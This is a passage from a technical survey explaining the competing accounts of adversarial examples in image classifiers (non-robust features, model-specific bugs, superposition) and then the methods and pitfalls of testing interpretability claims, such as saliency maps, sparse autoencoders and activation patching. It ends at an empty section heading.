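The result for random labels has a possible flaw, because a perturbation towards "cat" might add faint features that a person would recognise as cat-like, and the new network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and obtained a small amount of accuracy from it. Leakage can't easily explain the results for the fixed rule, where learning from the visible content would make the network mislabel normal images. Networks with other architectures also learned from the perturbations made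 for a ResNet-50, so the new network was not simply reconstructing the old one's weights.

The experiment doesn't show what the features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them are small parts of patterns that people do use, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To test this, they rebuilt the test pictures so that, as far as possible, the only useful features left were those used by an adversarially trained network. They made the new pictures the way model metamers of that network are made, but started from an unrelated photograph instead of random noise. If the features learned by a network trained only on relabelled pictures had nothing to do with visible patterns, that network should do no better than chance on the rebuilt ones.

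On CIFAR-10, the network scored 21% to 23% after training with random labels and 11% to 14% after training with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On the nine ImageNet categories, it scored 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with the fixed rule. The fixed-rule network only slightly beat guessing on CIFAR-10, but it should have scored below chance if the non-robust features had no connection to visible patterns. This is reasonable evidence that some non-robust features are fragments of familiar ones, though others may be unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

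### Whether the features are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should help a network however it is trained. They compared training on labels with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

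Li and colleagues trained networks by each method on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on the networks' activations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the measure of usefulness. On CIFAR-10, usefulness was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, and compare them to a meaningless mark added to every training picture in one category, which also predicts the label.

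The comparison goes too far. Such a mark is absent from ordinary photographs, but the networks in the relabelling experiment did well on ordinary photographs. A network trained to fill in missing patches never receives labels, so it gains little from learning a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. Its failure to learn the pattern doesn't show that the pattern contains no information about the label. Li and colleagues' experiments do show that the training method strongly affects whether a network learns these features, so the features are less general than the outline of a cat.

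### Defects of one trained model

Some adversarial images don't seem to involve useful features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. To find them, they trained four more networks with the same architecture and data as the attacked network but different random starting weights. They then measured how far a perturbation moved the four networks' average output, and divided that by the usual distance between their outputs for two ordinary pictures, one from the original category and one from the target category. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the category had changed, while a score near 0 means the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

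The researchers also made perturbations that fool the attacked network while the other four still answer correctly, using a method that Preetum Nakkiran introduced in 2019. They then applied the mild random changes used in training, which were flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. Ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. When the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with non-transferring images, the new networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations, scoring 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule.

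That comparison establishes that bugs exist, but not that they are common, because the researchers designed the non-transferring images to avoid affecting other networks. The scores of ordinary adversarial images are a better guide to how common bugs are:

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
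| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs are therefore most common at the smallest budgets, where people have the most trouble seeing the noise, and almost disappear at 8/255, where most people can find it if they look. The exact shares depend on an arbitrary cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the share at 1/255 is 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues also think bugs and non-robust features lie on a continuum.

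The paper's strongest evidence for two separate weaknesses is that training can reduce one without affecting the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel value needed to manipulate the useful features stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051, or about 13/255.

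However, the four comparison networks share the attacked network's architecture as well as its training pictures, so an attack may score high because of a weakness in the architecture rather than a property of the data.

### Interference from superposition

When a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap, because a layer with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues count this as superposition only if the network can still approximately recover each feature's value.

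Suppose each feature direction vᵢ has length 1, and the activation vector h is the sum of the directions multiplied by their activations aᵢ. A reading along the direction of feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

The sum on the right is interference. Each term is another feature's activation multiplied by that feature's overlap with feature j. In an ordinary picture most features are inactive, so interference stays small, and the network can learn to ignore readings below some threshold.

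Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 0.2, and 50 other features have directions that each overlap the target's by 0.1. In an ordinary picture, perhaps one of the 50 is fully active, at 1. It adds 0.1 to the target's reading, which is below the threshold. An attacker activates all 50 at 0.05. Together they add 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, which passes the threshold, so the network responds as if the target feature were present. Raising the target feature by 0.05 would have added only 0.05. If the other 50 directions were perpendicular to the target's, those features would have added nothing.

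Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that interference might explain adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with small artificial networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network encodes more features per dimension when each feature is rarely active, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in toy models, vulnerability to attacks one tenth as large as the average input more than triples as superposition forms. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training made the networks encode fewer features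 per dimension.

Their evidence from a practical network is weaker. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. To estimate superposition indirectly, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features with only a few active at once, and measured how well these could reconstruct the activations. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions of the ResNet-18.

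Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation for this. But one possibility is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features at the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This fits an attack that works through many features at once, but a one-step attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is probably a major factor, which is a more modest claim than the one in their title.

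Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. A small linear network received evidence for several categories, compressed it into fewer numbers than there were categories, and had to output the category with the most evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

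Suppose a network compresses its input with a matrix W, then computes the evidence for the current category along direction u and for the target category along direction v. The best attack of a given length is then proportional to Wᵀ(v − u). A standard gradient method found attacks whose cosine similarity with this prediction was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

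*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* correctly objects that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The same formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, with or without overlapping directions. Attacks fail on the uncompressed network, which is much better evidence that superposition is the cause.

The researchers then inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of vision transformers. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between the category directions predicted. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, although attacks could still succeed. The network with the stronger correlation was also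 much less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. (Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, produced a similarly high correlation without a narrow layer.)

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability but is not necessary for it. In vision transformers, they mainly measured the final layer, so they can't rule out interference in earlier layers of the networks where the final layer explained little of the vulnerability.

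### Why an attack on one network works on another

An adversarial image made with one network can often fool another with a different architecture. Both useful features and superposition can explain this, but a flaw peculiar to one set of weights can't.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. When they trained the same architectures in the ordinary way, the ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

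Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute transfer to how networks arrange overlapping features. They trained networks from different random starts and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were linked in pairs, 33% did. When activity was linked across all the categories, the networks arranged their features almost identically, apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. They also prove that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged.

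Under both explanations, transfer comes from the training data, so transfer alone is poor evidence for choosing between them. Li and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. Their results don't distinguish the two explanations either, because networks trained by different methods may learn different features, arrange them differently, or both.

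Springer and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are better than standard ones for making images that fool other networks. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from adversarially trained networks also change what people see.

### Which explanations are compatible

The simplest examples suggest that useful features and superposition can each cause vulnerability alone, although the papers' titles make them sound like rival explanations. The classifier with 100 weak cues only averages its inputs, so it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet an attacker can reverse nearly all its answers. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a network with enough dimensions resisted every attack, so the task didn't require fragile cues. The network became vulnerable when it had to compress the same data. Practical networks probably have both weaknesses.

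The two can also interact. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that small networks drop non-robust features during adversarial training. It proposes that this happens because an attacker can flip these features, which directly raises the loss, and because they interfere more with other features. Dropping them leaves fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions.

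Superposition may also cause some of the defects that Crawford and colleagues describe. When the inputs were independent in the task used by Stevinson and colleagues, each network arranged its features differently, and 95% of attacks failed to transfer. Crawford and colleagues' measure would presumably classify many of those attacks as bugs. An attack can be a bug and also involve superposition, because "bug" describes how the attack affects other networks, while superposition is a mechanism inside one network.

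The evidence shows that adversarial images do not all have the same cause. Networks learned to recognise ordinary photographs from relabelled adversarial images, which they could not have done if every such image exploited bugs. They learned nothing from the adversarial images that do not transfer between networks, though they should have if every image exploited useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept in a footnote that adversarial images can have other causes.

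Gorton and Lewis suggest, but haven't tested, that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation would contain interfering combinations of useful features. They would have to explain how a perturbation towards "cat" that works through features unrelated to cats could teach a new network to recognise ordinary cats.

### What adversarial training changes and costs

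Adversarial training changes the quantity that training tries to lower. Instead of the average loss on the training pictures, it minimises the average of the *highest* loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

choose θ to minimise the average of [highest value of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ].

Attacking the network at every step requires extra gradient calculations, so this takes much more computation than ordinary training.

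The example with weak cues shows why it can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the pictures also contain one strong cue that is either +1 or −1 and points the right way 95% of the time. A shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A network that ignores the 100 weak cues and relies on the strong one is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but it loses almost 5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

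Crawford and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 show a similar exchange.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The adversarially trained network makes about twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures, and it becomes less robust as the allowed changes to an image get larger. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites several studies that found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It also cites evidence that adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between groups of data, so accuracy may drop more for some groups than it does on average.

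The trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial data set on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although only adversarial training produces that classifier. Non-robust features can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks.

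It would be simpler to remove the fragile features from the training pictures and then train as usual. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding every training picture to match the activations of an adversarially trained network, and the new network resisted some attacks. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found little resistance when they used a more reliable set of attacks.

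Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 were not bugs, so Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust features again, even from the rebuilt pictures. They explain this partly by Springer and colleagues' finding that robust and non-robust features are entangled. For example, a picture with a recognisable cat's face also contains the whiskers, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on the whiskers.

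### Artefacts or real properties

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, warns against concluding too quickly that a network has discovered something about the world when it predicts labels from patterns that people can't see. He accepts that these patterns, called non-robust features, aren't just random noise, since they help to classify new pictures. But a useful pattern may still be an artefact, something that arises from the way a system processes its input.

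A lens flare is an artefact in this sense. It helps to locate the light source in a photograph, but it was not in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens. Buckner gives another example from his own cycling route, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

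A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to a person. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might not understand how the birds choose mates. Buckner adds that whether a pattern counts as an artefact can depend on someone's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

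The earlier research on race in chest X-rays illustrates the difficulty. Part of what the networks detected came from how staff had taken and processed the images rather than from the patients' bodies. The rest might still have been a property of the body. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that non-robust features are widespread in medical data. In such data, a faint pattern could be a real sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

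Buckner recommends studying which design choices produce which kinds of feature, as engineers did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators used to leave in their pictures. He also suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature. Networks with different architectures can learn from the same non-robust features, which suggests that the features aren't artefacts of one architecture, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they may be partly artefacts of training on labels. Neither result applies to every non-robust feature, and a fragment of a cat's whiskers is more plausibly real than a pattern unconnected to anything visible.

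Buckner's last suggestion is to test whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. If a network finds a pattern that predicts how a protein folds, and chemists can use that pattern to produce particular folds, the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact. Buckner concedes that this test may be too strict for some sciences. It is certainly too strict for most image classification, because whiskers are a real property of cats, but trimming them doesn't turn a cat into another animal.

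## How a claim about a learned feature is tested

Suppose a researcher concludes that one neuron, or unit, in an image classifier "detects dogs". That could mean that the unit responds to dogs and little else, that the network uses it to recognise dogs, or both. Researchers can test such a claim in several ways, and a unit can pass some of these tests even if the claim is false.

### The pictures that activate a unit most

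The usual first step is to run a large set of pictures through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the ones at the top. Suppose the set contains 50,000 pictures and the top 20 all show dogs. The counts for the whole set might still look like this:

| | Activates the unit | Doesn't activate it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows a dog | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
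| Shows no dog | 1,400 | 42,600 | 44,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

Only 30% of the pictures that activate the unit show a dog, and 90% of dog pictures don't activate it. The unit does have some connection with dogs, because a dog picture is about three times as likely to activate it as any other picture (10% compared with 3.2%). If later layers ignore weak activations, only the strongest ones might matter. But the top 20 are just 1% of the pictures that activate the unit, and someone who looks only at those can't tell what the other 99% show.

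The top 20 also can't separate dogs from things that accompany dogs, such as fur, collars or grass. Researchers often use saliency maps for this, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. In a map from another method, integrated gradients, the shape of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's positive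 and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

In another test, networks were trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Some of the saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map will almost always highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. The paper uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these pictures, and their maps differed from those of a random network. So a method that fails the 2018 test may still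 be informative on other pictures. A map can pass either test and still be incorrect, and nobody knows what the correct map is for ordinary photographs.

### Scoring a label on new inputs

A stricter test is to write down a label, such as "dogs", and use it to predict which new inputs will activate the unit. The score depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. Suppose a test has 20 pictures that activate the unit and 20 that don't. If the 20 activating pictures all activate it strongly, predictions based on the label "dogs" are right for about 38 of the 40 pictures. If they are instead a random sample of all the pictures that activate the unit, the predictions are right for about 24, not much better than tossing a coin.

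For language models, researchers usually automate this. A language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a label. The same model or another one then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, or to judge whether the right words in a passage are highlighted.

People can take the same kind of test. In older experiments with vision models, participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have left people guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could often eliminate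 the wrong picture. An earlier study had ranked the ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, by 83% to 80%, but the vision transformer comes out ahead when each score is compared with its baseline.

Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click where they expected a feature to appear in a new picture or to describe the feature in their own words, instead of choosing between two pictures. Participants first saw the nine pictures that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic picture made to activate it strongly. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers, two trained on labelled photographs and four "foundation models" trained more broadly. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the last two columns of the table show how well the autoencoders worked.

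| Model | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Confidence in description (1 to 5) | Share of activity the autoencoder reproduced | Features found again in a second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 3.61 | 72% | 80% |
| ViT-S (labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 3.43 | 71% | 65% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 | 73% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 | 82% | 51% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 | 90% | 77% |
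| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 | 80% | 84% |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located worst and described least consistently, so confidence in a label is poor evidence that the label is right. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained model of similar size. Accuracy on standard tasks didn't explain the gap. Features were much easier to understand in models whose features were confined to a small part of the picture (a correlation of 0.91 across the models), and in models that group objects into broad categories as people do. These correlations are suggestive at best because they come from only six models.

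The size of the gap also depends on the heatmaps used as the correct answers. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The new pictures were also ones in which the feature mattered to the model's answer, so a feature that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to many other things could do well on this test.

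### A probe for dogs

A probe usually tests a whole layer rather than a single unit. Suppose a probe trained on a layer's 512 numbers recognises dogs 95% of the time. That is good evidence that the layer contains information about dogs, at least for similar pictures, but the probe may give the unit in question a weight of zero. A probe restricted to that unit would do badly, since nine in ten dogs don't activate it.

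As the earlier example of outline and fur showed, a probe can also succeed when the network doesn't use the information. Its success doesn't establish that training put the information there either, because random weights preserve much of what is in the pixels. A useful control is to train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Someone has to label the pictures before a probe can be trained, so probes can only find properties that people have already thought of.

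### Splitting activity into features

The unit might respond to 1,400 pictures without dogs because it helps to encode several features at once, as happens in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It converts a layer's activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse, either by penalising large entries or by allowing only a fixed number of entries to be active. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. If one entry of z is active for dogs and nothing else, the researcher can make the claim about that feature instead of the unit.

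The autoencoder never reproduces h exactly. Researchers measure how close it gets by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.71 to 0.90, leaving 10% to 29% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part may be noise or may contain features the network uses.

A sparse autoencoder can score well on explained variance and still miss most of the features, because rare features contribute little to the variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When every feature was equally common, the best of four autoencoder designs recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in language models, all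 four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So if a dictionary contains no dog feature, that is weak evidence that the network has none.

The same team then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, also at random values. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

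| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because training can turn a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature until its cosine with that feature is 0.6 and still stay within the limit. That leaves room for a good deal of learning. These results show that high scores on these measures can't establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

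Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, using models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. In many settings, autoencoders fitted to the randomised models scored about as well on written labels and reconstruction as those fitted to the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

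One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves some of that structure. The label "the word *dog*" could then be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned. But the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while the random models' features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. A researcher who claims that a feature stands for dogs in general can therefore check whether it also responds to "spaniel" and "puppy", and whether a random model has a feature that does the same.

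Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

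Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Colin and colleagues, who found 50% to 84%, required a cosine of only 0.5. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

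As a group, the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise, but each run divides that region differently. In four dimensions, for example, two runs can each produce four perpendicular directions that span the same space, even though no direction from one run has a cosine above 0.5 with any from the other. Under the 0.7 rule, none of those features would count as having reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in explained variance. This makes a dog feature easier to reproduce, though a feature could also recur because every run uses the same text and the same kind of autoencoder.

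### Changing the activation and watching the output

Researchers can test whether the network uses the dog unit by changing the unit's activation. They might set it to zero while the network processes dog pictures, or replace it with the value from a dog picture while the network processes a cat picture. If the network's answers change accordingly, the unit affects how it labels those pictures. The unit might still detect fur rather than dogs, because removing information about fur could also stop a network from recognising dogs.

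Researchers can also copy activity along one direction v instead of from one unit. If h is the activation vector for the cat and h′ is the one for the dog, they replace h with h + v(v·(h′ − h)), where v has length 1. This kind of copying, called activation patching, can produce the expected answer by a route the network does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. In a version for cats and dogs, the network has three hidden units:

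- The first is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, but has no connection to the output.
- The second is 0 for every ordinary picture, but has a weight of 2 on the output.
- The third is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and has a weight of 1.

In this example, the output is twice the second unit plus the third. A cat gives activations of (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1, and a dog gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of +1. Copying from the dog to the cat along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the cat's activations to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = +1, or "dog". The direction therefore seems to carry the information about dogs, even though the third unit alone determines the output on ordinary pictures. To check for this, the paper removes the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeats the copy. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is 0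 for both animals, so copying it changes nothing.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) note in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that researchers disagree about how often that happens in practice. To study it, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The added units stayed inactive on every test sentence, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

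Liu and Chen were especially interested in distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until copying along it produces the desired answer. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task got more than half of their effect from the planted units. They had designed the pathways to be easy to reach, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is in ordinary models.

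On the same task, measuring how far an intervention moves the activations from their nearest natural neighbours was worse than guessing at identifying the successes that worked by the wrong route. Liu and Chen's test forces later units back into their natural ranges and measures how much of the answer disappears. It detected the wrong-route successes well (an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted units left their natural ranges. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, though improved versions of the test helped on some of those models.

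The researchers also applied the test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. The low figures are evidence against one kind of hidden pathway, but they don't settle whether the harder kind is present.

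A very large effect can also mislead. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the entire activation vector, even though that vector includes the chosen direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of copying a vector's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole vector. In one of their examples, where a small language model judges a film review, copying along the trained direction changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole vector. The rest of the vector must therefore push the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the whole vector's effect.

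The direction doesn't contain more information than the vector. Training rewarded the largest possible effect, so it favoured a direction that left out the opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher testing the dog unit should therefore report the effect of copying the whole layer as well as the effect of copying the unit.

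Another test is whether a finding helps anyone do something. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work this way, and lists some successes. In one, a robot-learning project estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance, and achieved the best results so far with a third of the original data. The paper also criticises the field for making too few comparisons with simpler methods, since prompting and further training often control a language model better than changing its activations does.

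Using a finding successfully in practice is evidence that it is more than an artefact of the analysis, but weaker evidence that the feature's label is correct. If turning down a unit labelled "dog" stops a classifier from calling wolves dogs, an engineer has solved the problem even if the unit detects fur.

### Whether an explanation can be both meaningful and faithful

A researcher might establish exactly which feature a network uses and still be unable to explain it to anyone. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this will happen with networks trained in the ordinary way. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

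1. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.
2. Photographs contain non-robust features that predict the label well, and ordinary networks rely on them.
3. People can't make sense of non-robust features.
4. A faithful explanation has to include the features that the network relied on.
5. An explanation that is meaningful to people can include only features that they can make sense of.
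6. Explanations of ordinary networks therefore can't be both meaningful and faithful.

Ilyas and colleagues add that methods designed to produce cleaner explanations hide features the network depends on. They propose training the network to rely on features people can understand. Their conclusion applies only to networks that use non-robust features.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. The relabelling experiment showed that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs, though not how much a given answer depends on them. The third premise is the weakest. Ilyas and colleagues describe the features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature is brittle if a small change to the image can reverse it, and such a feature can still be easy to describe. Suppose the camera that took all the dog pictures made every second column of pixels two brightness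 levels lighter. Nobody would see the stripes, and a tiny change would erase them, but a program could measure them and anyone could understand what they are.

People often use instruments to understand things they can't see, such as ultraviolet markings on petals. Chest X-rays contain a cue to race that people can't see, and Lotter traced part of it to the view of the chest and the processing of the image. Premise 3 is plausible for many non-robust features if "meaningful" means recognisable by eye, but doubtful if it means that people can describe and test the feature. A radiologist checking an X-ray on a screen may need to recognise the feature by eye, while an engineer with measuring software may only need to be able to describe and test it.

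A change that looks like noise may also combine many features that people can name, such as the fragments of familiar patterns that Springer and colleagues found, or the ordinary features whose small changes add up under superposition. Ilyas and colleagues consider a related possibility raised by Gabriel Goh. A useful robust feature, such as a dog's outline, could combine with a useless fragile pattern to form one feature that counts as useful and non-robust. They reject this explanation of their results because a network trained on the relabelled pictures would then have learned only the useless pattern and failed on ordinary photographs. That is a good reason to reject combinations with useless patterns, but it doesn't exclude combinations of whiskers, fur and other nameable fragments that are each slightly useful.

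However, a full explanation of this kind could be very long. A list of the hundreds of features active in the network that Gorton and Lewis attacked might be faithful, and each item meaningful, but nobody could take it all in. Shortening the list would make it easier to understand but less faithful. So even if premise 3 is false, there is a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding, although it is a matter of degree.

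### Concepts that people lack

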